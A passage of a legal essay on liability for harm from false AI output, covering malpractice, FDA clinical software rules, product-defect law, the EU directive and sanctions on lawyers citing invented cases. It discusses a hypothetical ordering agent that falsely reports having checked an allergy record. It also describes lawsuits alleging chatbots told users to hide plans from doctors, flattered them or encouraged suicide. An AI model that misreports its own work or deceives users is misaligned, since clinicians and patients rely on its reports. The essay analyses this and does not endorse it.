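Etkin and Joralemon argue that doctors may have to ask patients about advice from AI. In a 2024 survey they cite, 21.5 percent of 2,406 American adults had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medication because of it. As it becomes more foreseeable that patients will act on such advice, a court might decide that a reasonably careful doctor would have asked about it. Doctors already have to ask what their patients are taking, but the answer may leave out a drug the patient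 has stopped taking on a chatbot's advice, or one they are thinking of starting. Etkin and Joralemon suggest adding a short question about chatbot advice at intake and recording how the doctor dealt with the answer.

This is a prediction about malpractice law, and they cite no court that has imposed a duty to ask patients about AI use. Asking would take little time, and many patients won't raise the subject themselves. In an American Medical Association (AMA) survey of nearly 1,700 doctors, 29 percent had never had a patient mention using AI. But asking won't always work. Ynet's *Don't Tell the Doctor* (2026) reports on a lawsuit by the parents of a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle, who died after following what they describe as ChatGPT's plan for stopping her epilepsy medication. They allege that the chatbot told her to hide the plan from her doctor. If that is true, it would be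 unfair to blame a doctor who had asked and received a false answer, and a duty to ask should not let the developer shift part of the liability for its chatbot's advice to the doctor.

### The FDA's test for clinical software

Federal regulators ask a similar question about a clinician's judgment, though for a different purpose. A law of December 2016 exempts some software from regulation as a medical device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software has to meet four criteria:

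1. It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health-care professional.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion is the closest to the learned intermediary rule, because it also depends on a professional who can exercise independent judgment. In guidance dated January 29, 2026, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in testing. It also recommends that the software show what is unknown about the patient, including missing or corrupted data. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the criterion, because the clinician is unlikely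 to have time for a review. The FDA also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, as a reason to exclude such software, and it considers how automated the software is.

The guidance is not binding, and it leaves some gaps. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A prescription renewal probably doesn't, but a clinician with 60 to approve before lunch may have no more time for each than someone in an emergency. Covington also says the new guidance doesn't address AI or tools for patients. However, the FDA does state that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device, and it refers developers to its existing policies on such products.

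The ordering agent's allergy check may not qualify as exempt software, even though the FDA gives drug-allergy notifications as an example. The agent's message showed no basis for its conclusion and did not mention that the allergy data was missing, so it fell well short of what the FDA recommends. It is also unclear whether an exemption for recommendations would cover an agent that sends the order. But the test is what the software is *intended* to allow, so a single false report would not necessarily bring the agent under device regulation.

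Passing the test could affect the argument in court, though it doesn't settle who pays for an injury. A developer that designed its software for independent review can argue that the clinician should have carried one out. The patient can then ask what the clinician could have reviewed. If the agent provided only a sentence claiming that it had checked the allergy entry, the clinician had nothing to review. The developer's argument would be quite strong if the agent had instead provided a link to the entry and the time it last opened it.

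### What courts have decided so far

There is very little case law on clinicians misled by AI, and no well-known American decision applies the learned intermediary rule to a false report from a generative model. The nearest rulings involve older software or other kinds of harm. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* discusses *Sampson v. HeartWise*, in which the license for a heart disease prevention program left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans. The law firm presents the license as an example of a contract that can help a vendor defend itself. A hospital that signs such a license may have accepted responsibility in its dealings with the vendor, but the patient is not a party to that agreement.

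More lawsuits concern chatbots that advise people directly. In May 2025 a federal court allowed design defect claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed, and the case settled in January 2026 before an appeals court reviewed that decision. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports on a suit that accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license. These cases may show what a developer owes a patient when there is no intermediary, but they won't determine how much a clinician's approval matters.

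Some scholars expect that a clinician's failure to use a good AI tool could eventually count as malpractice. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) argues that under UK law a doctor isn't automatically negligent for declining to follow an AI, even one that outperforms the average doctor. The legal standard is what a human could reasonably understand and act on at the time. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that American juries may be less forgiving. A clinician could therefore be blamed for trusting the agent in one case and for overruling it in another.

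In November 2026 the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended, according to *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations, and hospitals to be responsible for harmful errors by AI tools that they require doctors to use. The AMA represents doctors, so its position is unsurprising, but the last proposal fits the prescription case well if the hospital had required its clinicians to order through the agent. It is harder to say whether approving a renewal without opening the allergy record counts as using the agent as intended.

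## When is a false answer a product defect?

A patient who can't win by challenging the developer's warnings can still argue that the ordering agent was defective. *Product liability* is often strict, so the patient might not have to prove that the developer was careless or knew about false reports. But it covers only products, and American courts have long refused to treat information as a product.

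### Mushrooms and aeronautical charts

In 1988, two mushroom enthusiasts ate wild mushrooms they had picked, relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which were safe. They became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book, alleging that the book gave misleading information about identifying the most deadly species. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against them in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991).

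The judges said a book's paper and print can be a product, but not its ideas. They feared that people would be less willing to share ideas if publishers had to pay for errors even when they weren't at fault. The claimants suggested applying this rule only to instructions for dangerous activities, but the court thought that line impossible to draw. The negligence claim failed too, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of its books.

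The claimants' best argument was that the mushroom guide resembled aeronautical charts made by the company Jeppesen, which several courts had treated as products. In *Fluor v. Jeppesen* (1985), for example, the claimant complained that a chart did not show the highest ground around a landing site, contrary to the company's own design standards. The Ninth Circuit accepted these decisions but thought a chart was a technical tool, like a compass, while the guide was more like a book about how to use one.

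The court explained that a product can be defective without hurting anyone by physical force. A compass is defective if it explodes in your hand, but also if it malfunctions and leads you over a cliff. The court added that software that "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might be treated like the compass. This was a passing remark in 1991, and the judges were not thinking of language models.

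### Where an AI's answer falls

An AI can produce both kinds of text. An essay on the history of antibiotics is close to a book, but the agent's message about the allergy record is much closer to a compass reading. It reported a fact about one patient for immediate use, and the software was meant to supply such facts. The worry about free speech carries little weight here, because requiring accurate reports of allergy checks would not deter anyone from expressing ideas.

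A chatbot's answer about whether two drugs are safe together is harder to classify. It is specific and practical, like an aeronautical chart, but the same information appears in textbooks, and *Winter* cites a case in which a nursing student injured by a remedy from a nursing textbook sued and lost. A textbook leaves the reader to apply general information, whereas a chatbot can apply it to the user's age, symptoms and other medicines. That makes the answer less like a book and more like a pharmacist's advice, which the law usually treats as a service and judges by the standard of reasonable care.

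The patient's claim becomes stronger if the AI also acts. Without mentioning the message, the patient could then say that drug-ordering software sent an order for a drug listed as an allergy in the patient's record. The developer would answer that the agent sent exactly the order the clinician had approved, so only the information was wrong. I don't think a court should accept this, because the approval request is part of how the software works. A machine is defective if its control panel shows that a safety guard is closed when it is open, even though the panel only displays information.

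*Winter* also mentions that a publisher can take on more responsibility by endorsing a product. A California court held that the magazine *Good Housekeeping* could be liable when a product it had examined and given its seal of approval proved defective. A message that an allergy check is complete encourages the same kind of trust.

### Three kinds of defect

A court would probably treat the false allergy report as a matter of design rather than as a *manufacturing defect*, which is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. The software that served this patient was presumably identical to every other copy, so all copies share the tendency to make an occasional false report. The report does look a little like a manufacturing defect, since the developer never intended it and most of the agent's reports may be accurate. A maker is liable for manufacturing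 defects however careful its factory was, so if courts accepted the comparison, the developer would be liable for every harmful false report, no matter how well it had trained the model.

A *design defect* makes every copy of a product unreasonably dangerous. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues for wider product liability, describes California's two tests for such a defect. Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the *risk-utility test*, which Californian courts call risk-benefit, a design is defective unless its benefits outweigh its risks, given the cost and feasibility of a safer alternative. In California, once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many other states require the claimant to prove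 that a reasonable alternative existed.

The patient has a good argument under the consumer-expectation test. People know that an AI can misjudge a difficult question, but someone using hospital software would hardly expect it to report a check that never took place, and jurors can understand why without technical training. The test's weakness is that expectations can fall, so if false reports became widely known, a developer could argue that nobody expected the reports to be accurate.

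To illustrate how the risk-utility test might work, using invented numbers, suppose the agent falsely reports an allergy check once in every 5,000 orders, and one in 100 of those reports leads to a $200,000 injury. That is one injury per 500,000 orders, or an average loss of 40 cents per order.

| Precaution | Cost per order | Average loss it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Software blocks any claim of a check that the access log doesn't support | 1 cent | 40 cents |
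| Clinician spends two minutes opening the record, at $120 an hour | $4 | 40 cents |

On these figures, leaving out the software check looks like a design defect, while requiring clinicians to repeat every check would cost ten times what it saved. This depends heavily on the error rate. If the agent misreported one check in 100, the average loss would be $20 per order, and even the clinician's two minutes would be worth paying for. The figures exclude any other mistakes the clinician might notice in the record.

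Proving that a safer design existed may be difficult in other AI cases. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that no one programs a language model's individual answers. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses certain words or sometimes makes a mistake. But fixing the allergy report doesn't require changing the model, because ordinary software can compare the message with the access log. It would be much harder to show how a chatbot could avoid giving bad advice about drugs without refusing to give good advice.

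The log check also affects which company is responsible. If a vendor built the ordering software around another company's model, the missing check is a defect in the vendor's product. The model company might still be liable if the model itself was defective, but not just because someone else used it badly. A hospital that only uses the software is not normally a seller, so the patient would have to sue it for negligence instead.

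A *warning defect* is a failure to give instructions or warnings that would have made the product reasonably safe. A general notice that the agent makes mistakes would probably not protect the developer from liability here, since American courts often don't accept a warning in place of a safer design that was reasonably available. A claim based on a missing warning can fail if the user already understood the danger. In Florida, for example, such a user can't show that a warning would have prevented the injury.

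Another rule makes a seller strictly liable for physical harm if the seller misrepresents the quality of its goods to the public, even innocently. It could apply if a vendor advertised that its agent always opens the allergy record. But the rule protects consumers who relied on the claim, and the patient had probably never seen the advertisement.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against the company behind Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell, had spent a great deal of time on the app and died by suicide in 2024. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that strict product liability did not apply because the chatbot was software rather than a tangible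 good.

On May 21, 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. It held that the app was a product where the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions" within it. Garcia had objected to content, such as what the characters said about suicide, and to design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects.

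The company also argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The judge declined to accept this at that early stage because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model were speech. According to the National Law Review, AI companies may also rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content supplied by others. That defense would fit poorly if a developer's agent had misreported its own work, because the developer's own product would have produced the false report.

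In its ruling, the court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the case settled in January 2026 before a jury could decide whether the app was defective. In *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) see a shift from treating software as a service to treating it as a product. But Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reported in February 2026 that courts had not yet adopted a general theory of duty or defect for AI.

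The patient could still rely on *Garcia* by complaining about the software's design, which allowed it to report a check without any record of one. If the patient complained only that the message was false, the developer could reply that the claim was about expression. But the distinction is rather weak, because a claimant can trace almost any harmful message to a design choice, such as the absence of a filter. If courts accept every such argument, the exception for ideas and expression will give developers very little protection.

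Courts also disagree about similar software. SCOCAblog describes several rulings about social media, in which companies argued that they provided a service.

| Case | Is it a product? |
|---|---|
| *K.G.M. v. Meta* (California) | No, the platforms are services |
| *Neville v. Snap* (California) | Not decided, because "product or service" may be a false choice |
| Federal social media litigation | Not as a whole, but particular features may be |

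The product liability claims in *K.G.M.* never went to the jury, but the claimant still won in March 2026, when the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms. A patient who failed to persuade a court that the ordering agent was a product could also sue for negligent design, but would have to prove that someone had been careless. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Congress, would classify AI systems as products.

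### The *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*

The largest group of American lawsuits over a chatbot is in San Francisco, where a Superior Court of California order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together twelve cases against OpenAI on February 3, 2026 (JCCP 5431). The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions or encouraged suicide. They blame design choices such as a lasting memory of personal details, human-like mannerisms and a tendency to flatter, and say OpenAI tested the product too little and failed to warn people.

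The parents in one of these cases, *Raine v. OpenAI*, rely on the consumer-expectation test, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. They argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

In the February order, the judge decided only that the cases had enough in common for one court to manage them together. OpenAI supported this, while two of the claimants opposed it. The judge did not consider whether ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI's filings in the proceeding call it "a software-based service". McWaters and Stubblefield therefore read too much into the proceeding's title when they treat it as further evidence that courts are embracing product liability for AI.

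A federal judge has also refused to dismiss or pause a related lawsuit over a murder and suicide, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling concerned whether the federal court should defer to a similar state case, so it does not help decide what counts as a defect.

Courts have received many new filings since September 2026, but apparently no ruling has settled whether ChatGPT is a product. In October OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three lawsuits over a shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, let alone a defective one (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In November Google faced a product liability suit over its Gemini AI on school laptops, which a couple blame for their 13-year-old daughter's suicide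 plan (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, including that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable". The suits also raise concerns about agents that act deceptively or against the user's intentions, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. These allegations are the closest to the clinician's case, but they don't concern an injury that followed a misinformed approval.

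### The medical-advice lawsuits

Three lawsuits filed in 2026 concern false or dangerous medical advice. All the facts below are allegations, and no court has decided whether they are true.

Leila Turner-Scott sued OpenAI on May 12 over the overdose of her son, Samuel Nelson, a college student. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax with kratom, an herbal drug, on the day he overdosed. The family's claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence, and they want the court to make OpenAI pause its health products. OpenAI replied that the conversations used a version that is no longer available and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care.

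In the complaint, Nelson's family alleges that ChatGPT at first refused to answer his questions about drugs, and began to coach him only after OpenAI updated the model in 2024. If that is true, the family can point to the earlier version as a feasible safer design. OpenAI could answer that a model that refuses more questions is less useful to people who ask for legitimate reasons.

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued on July 22. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law say in a press release, *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, that ChatGPT repeatedly misdiagnosed the symptoms of blood clots in his lungs and advised him against going to the hospital. Winters says he had serious symptoms for six weeks and nearly died. His eight claims include negligence and breaches of California's consumer protection and privacy laws.

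The parents of a Seattle engineer who died after changing her epilepsy medication sued OpenAI in October. They allege that ChatGPT was effectively practicing medicine without a license, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

These claims fit the distinction in *Garcia* less well than a claim about the ordering agent would. They are mainly about bad advice, which is close to the "ideas or expressions" that the Florida court left out. The lawyers therefore emphasize missing safeguards and a design that encourages users to trust the chatbot. Unlike the clinician's patient, these users acted on the advice themselves, so OpenAI can argue that they should have asked a doctor.

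### The EU's new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly includes software as a product, and its preamble mentions AI systems and cloud-based programs. The directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, but exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Products sold earlier remain under a 1985 directive, which left the status of software in doubt.

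The preamble also states that information is not a product, which keeps something like the rule in *Winter*. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes, and a reader who did so suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. An AI company might cite this case to defend a chatbot's medical advice. It would be less help in defending the ordering agent, because the directive treats the system as a product and the false report was a failure in how that system worked.

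A product is defective under the directive if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after its release. If the product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, they must also consider any failure to do so. This test would fit a separate allergy-checking tool particularly well. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes, and warnings alone don't make a defective product safe.

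The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, unless the data is used for professional purposes. The patient could therefore claim under the directive for the allergic reaction, but the shop owner could not claim for the lost sales records. Someone whose agent deleted a family photo collection might also have a claim, though there may be no financial loss if a free backup exists.

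### Proving the defect in Europe

The patient still has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if

- the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence,
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or
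- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

If an AI reports a check that never happened, that could count as an obvious malfunction once the access log is available. If the defect is established and the injury is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, a claimant may have to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

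These rules help a patient who can't see the company's records, but they don't make the company automatically liable. A patient who could show only that the reaction happened after an AI placed the order would still lose.

### Whose fault reduces the award

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person does not shrink because someone else's act, such as the clinician's approval, also contributed to the harm. It may shrink or disappear if the injured person was at fault, for example by carelessly approving the action themselves.

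Suppose a European patient loses €200,000 after a clinician approves an order based on an agent's false allergy report, and a court considers the clinician 30 percent responsible. If the agent was defective, its manufacturer still owes the patient the full €200,000. The manufacturer may then try to recover €60,000 from the clinician or the hospital, depending on national law. If the patient had instead used a similar agent at home and approved the order personally, a court that found the patient 30 percent at fault could reduce the award to €140,000.

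This is sensible for the clinician's patient, who should not receive less because two other parties disagree about their shares. It is less generous to people who approve actions for themselves. The directive's preamble gives failing to install a safety update as an example of fault, but doesn't make clear whether believing a false message from the product would also count. National courts will have to decide, and a manufacturer should find it hard to blame a user for not checking when its own product produced a message saying no check was needed.

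The directive forbids contracts, including terms of service, from excluding or limiting a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. So a license that gives a clinic final responsibility for every decision would not defeat a European patient's claim against the vendor.

### National law and the withdrawn AI directive

EU countries had until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 that removes the country's €85 million ceiling on liability for injuries caused by the same defect. Countries have little freedom to depart from the directive, but they may decide whether to keep a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defense would be of little help to developers whose models falsely report completed work, since developers already know this happens. The United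 Kingdom still applies its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which it modeled on the old EU directive.

Under the new directive, a hospital that uses an AI agent is liable as a manufacturer only in special cases, for instance if it substantially modifies the agent or sells it under its own name. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped people sue deployers and developers for negligence. Courts could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the defendant's fault led to the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who wants to hold the hospital responsible for how it deployed the agent must therefore rely mainly on national negligence and medical liability law.

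## When must the user check what the AI says?

Whatever claim an injured person brings, someone is likely to answer that the user should have checked what the AI said. Courts have dealt with this argument most often in cases about lawyers who cited court decisions that an AI had invented. In those cases, courts have fairly consistently held the lawyer responsible for checking everything. They have ruled much less often on other users, and they disagree about how much weight to give a warning that AI can make mistakes.

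### *Mata v. Avianca*

The best-known ruling on lawyers' duty to check AI output is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal trial judge in Manhattan issued in June 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart hit his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had always worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He asked ChatGPT, which he took to be a kind of super search engine, for cases supporting Mata's side, and it invented them. Schwartz could not practice in the federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing that cited them. LoDuca read it for style but looked up none of the cases.

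Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of the cases, and the court ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. One of the supposed opinions confused the District of Columbia with Washington State and cited itself as precedent.

Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role". Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or files a document certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public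 database of such decisions that the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin maintains.

Schwartz came close to arguing that the AI had deceived him. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that the case existed and was available in the main legal databases. In May he presented this exchange as an assurance of reliability. In June he told the court that he had asked only after becoming suspicious, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicion. He had also tried to look the case up himself and failed. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith, so *Mata* doesn't settle what should happen to a lawyer who sincerely believes such an assurance. But the assurance was a poor check because it came from the program that had invented the case. The clinician in the prescription case had similar evidence, an agent's statement about its own work.

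### *Ayinde v Haringey*

The leading English ruling is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which covered two cases. In the first, a trainee barrister, Sarah Forey, had cited five nonexistent decisions for a man seeking temporary housing from a London council. She denied using AI for her research but later accepted that she might have unknowingly read AI-generated search summaries. The judges thought she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that either would be contempt of court. They decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her training, but they referred her to her regulator. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law center she was working with to pay the council £2,000 each.

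In the second case, the client had done the legal research. Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank for £89.4 million and had found authorities using AI tools and other online sources. His solicitor, Abid Hussain, used them without checking. Of the 45 citations before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and one of those was attributed to the judge handling the application. The High Court accepted that Hussain had not known the cases were fake, which ruled out contempt, but it called his conduct a "lamentable failure" to check and referred him to his regulator too.

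The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the official law reports, before using them in court or in advice to a client. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work. A tax tribunal had suggested that users could reduce the risk by asking the AI not to answer if it was unsure, but the High Court doubted that this makes much difference.

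The court cleared a paralegal at the law center, who had repeatedly asked Forey for copies of the cases and had followed her supervisor's instructions. It referred the supervisor to his regulator because he had responded inadequately when the council's solicitor pointed out the problem. The judges also expected the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to ensure that their lawyers comply. In the prescription case, the equivalent of these heads would be the hospital's managers, so even a strict duty on the user need not excuse the user's employer.

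### The American appeals courts in 2026

Several US federal appeals courts have since taken the same position. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), the Fifth Circuit fined the lawyer Heather Hersh $2,500 after she filed a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The court wrote that if ignorance of the risks was ever an excuse, it no longer is. It had earlier considered a rule requiring people to certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but decided that its existing rules were sufficient.

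The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) shows most clearly what lawyers do wrong in these cases. Mike Sethi and William Rounds represented three people seeking asylum. Unlicensed law graduates drafted the firm's briefs, and no licensed lawyer read the cases cited in them. The opening brief cited two cases that did not exist. The lawyers first blamed typing or copying errors, and at the hearing Rounds denied several times that anyone had used AI before conceding that it was possible. The court suspended both men from practicing before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company.

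The lawyers broke the rules when they signed and filed briefs with false citations. It generally doesn't matter whether an AI or the lawyer made the citations up, and the judges stressed that using AI had broken no rule.

The duty to check also applies when the tool was designed for lawyers. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a criminal appeal in the Sixth Circuit, the court-appointed lawyer had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, an AI product for lawyers. The court removed him from the case and denied him payment for his work on it, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes the opinion as holding that duties of competence and candor "apply no matter the tools attorneys use".

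Evidence supported that caution. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI tools for legal research gave false or unsupported answers 17 to 33 percent of the time, though the products have changed since the researchers tested them. The Ninth Circuit used the same study to distinguish fabricated cases from real cases that don't support the point a lawyer cites them for. The court thinks the second problem may be more dangerous, because a quick search confirms that the case exists and only a close reading reveals the mistake.

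Courts agree that lawyers must check AI output but differ on the penalty for failing to do so. The law firm Kegler Brown makes this point by comparing *Farris* with *Dec v. Mullin*, which the Seventh Circuit decided four days earlier. The Tenth Circuit fined a Maryland lawyer $1,000 for citing nonexistent cases in an appeal over her own claims against Frontier Airlines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). The Sixth Circuit sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers over more than 24 fake citations, the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog reports. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports what an expert called the largest such award from any Canadian court or tribunal.

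Penalties often depend more on how a lawyer behaves after someone finds the error than on the error itself. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits wrote that they might have been more lenient if the lawyers had been honest, and Castel made a similar remark in *Mata*. So the size of a fine is a poor guide to how wrong it was to trust the AI.

These mistakes can also harm lawyers' clients. In September 2026 New Mexico's highest court dealt with an appeal against a murder conviction, and the appeal included police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

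### The number of cases

Charlotin's database listed 2,184 decisions worldwide on October 10, 2026, up from 1,455 on May 17. Vaquill AI analyzed a copy in October and found 1,492 U.S. decisions, including 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The U.S. entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. A separate British count, Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases on October 28.

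Charlotin's database includes any decision in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged, so not every entry is a sanction. Vaquill AI found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The median sum was $3,000 among the 158 entries that recorded one. The database can't show how often AI misleads lawyers, because nobody knows how many filings contained unnoticed errors or how many lawyers used AI without any problem.

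### Why lawyers can't blame the tool

A lawyer who delegates the drafting of a document is still responsible for it. LoDuca had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years, but trusting him was no defense. Lawyers are responsible to the court as well as to their clients, because judges need to be able to rely on what lawyers submit. The other side won't always catch a mistake, and in *LNU* the government's lawyers did not mention the fake cases in their answering brief.

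The tool's quality is mostly irrelevant when a court decides whether to discipline a lawyer, because the lawyer, not the developer, made a promise to the court by signing the document.

Someone who wanted to blame the clinician could cite these rulings, since a clinician is also a professional and the allergy record, like a law report, is authoritative and easy to consult. But pressing an approval button doesn't usually certify that the person has made their own inquiry. Lawyers also tend to have more time. Schwartz had obtained a one-month extension before filing his fake cases, whereas a clinician may have only a minute or two for each order. The lawyer cases are good authority for checking a source before vouching for it, but they don't establish that every professional must repeat every check an AI reports.

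### Whether the toolmaker is also at fault

None of these rulings decided whether the AI's developer was also to blame. The Fifth Circuit said that invented answers result from how developers train and structure their models, and cited OpenAI's explanation of the problem, but drew no legal conclusion. The court also didn't establish which product caused Hersh's errors. Courts often don't need to find out, and the database doesn't identify the tool in 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers.

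A sanction also doesn't settle how to divide a loss. Castel had to set a penalty large enough to deter similar conduct, and didn't have to divide fault between the lawyers and OpenAI. If a client lost a good claim because of invented citations and sued the lawyer, the lawyer could still try to recover part of the damages from the developer. But the lawyer would need to show justifiable reliance, and the developer could cite *Fletcher* as evidence that competent lawyers no longer trust unchecked output. That defense would have been weaker in early 2023, when Schwartz was using ChatGPT for the first time and few lawyers had heard of AI inventing cases.

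It is also unclear how much checking is enough. Confirming that a case exists takes seconds, but finding out whether it supports an argument can take an hour. The Ninth Circuit tells lawyers to read everything they cite, but it didn't have to consider a lawyer who had read every case carefully and still missed a subtle error that an AI had introduced.

### People without lawyers

People who represent themselves also have to check, at least in principle. Rule 11 applies to an "unrepresented party", and the Fifth Circuit noted that they can face sanctions for the same misconduct. It cited a 2025 decision by a federal court in Mississippi that made a self-represented claimant pay Amazon's costs of responding to fabricated citations. Charlotin lists a June 2023 case in Maine where the court dismissed the person's complaint and awarded legal fees.

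Courts are often more forgiving, though. What counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances, and someone without legal training may not know where to look. In *Harber*, a British tax case from 2023, a woman appealing against a penalty presented nine invented decisions, which she said a friend in a solicitor's office had provided. She had not heard of the public websites where she could have checked them. In another English case, *Olsen* (2025), the judge decided "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly" against contempt proceedings because he doubted that anyone could prove the appellants knew a case summary was fake. An Australian court imposed no penalty when it dismissed an appeal that relied on fictitious authorities. In *Ayinde*, the judges accepted Al-Haroun's apology and concentrated on his solicitor.

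This leniency affects the penalty, and the invented case still doesn't help the person who cited it. But it suggests that courts expect more checking from people with the training and resources to do it. On that approach, courts would treat the clinician more like the lawyers, and the shop owner whose agent wrongly reports that some files are duplicates more like Harber.

### The Hangzhou ruling

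Many AI services warn users that the AI's answers may be wrong. If a warning were always enough to avoid liability, developers would rarely have to compensate anyone who believed a wrong answer. A Chinese court has come fairly close to accepting such a warning as a defense.

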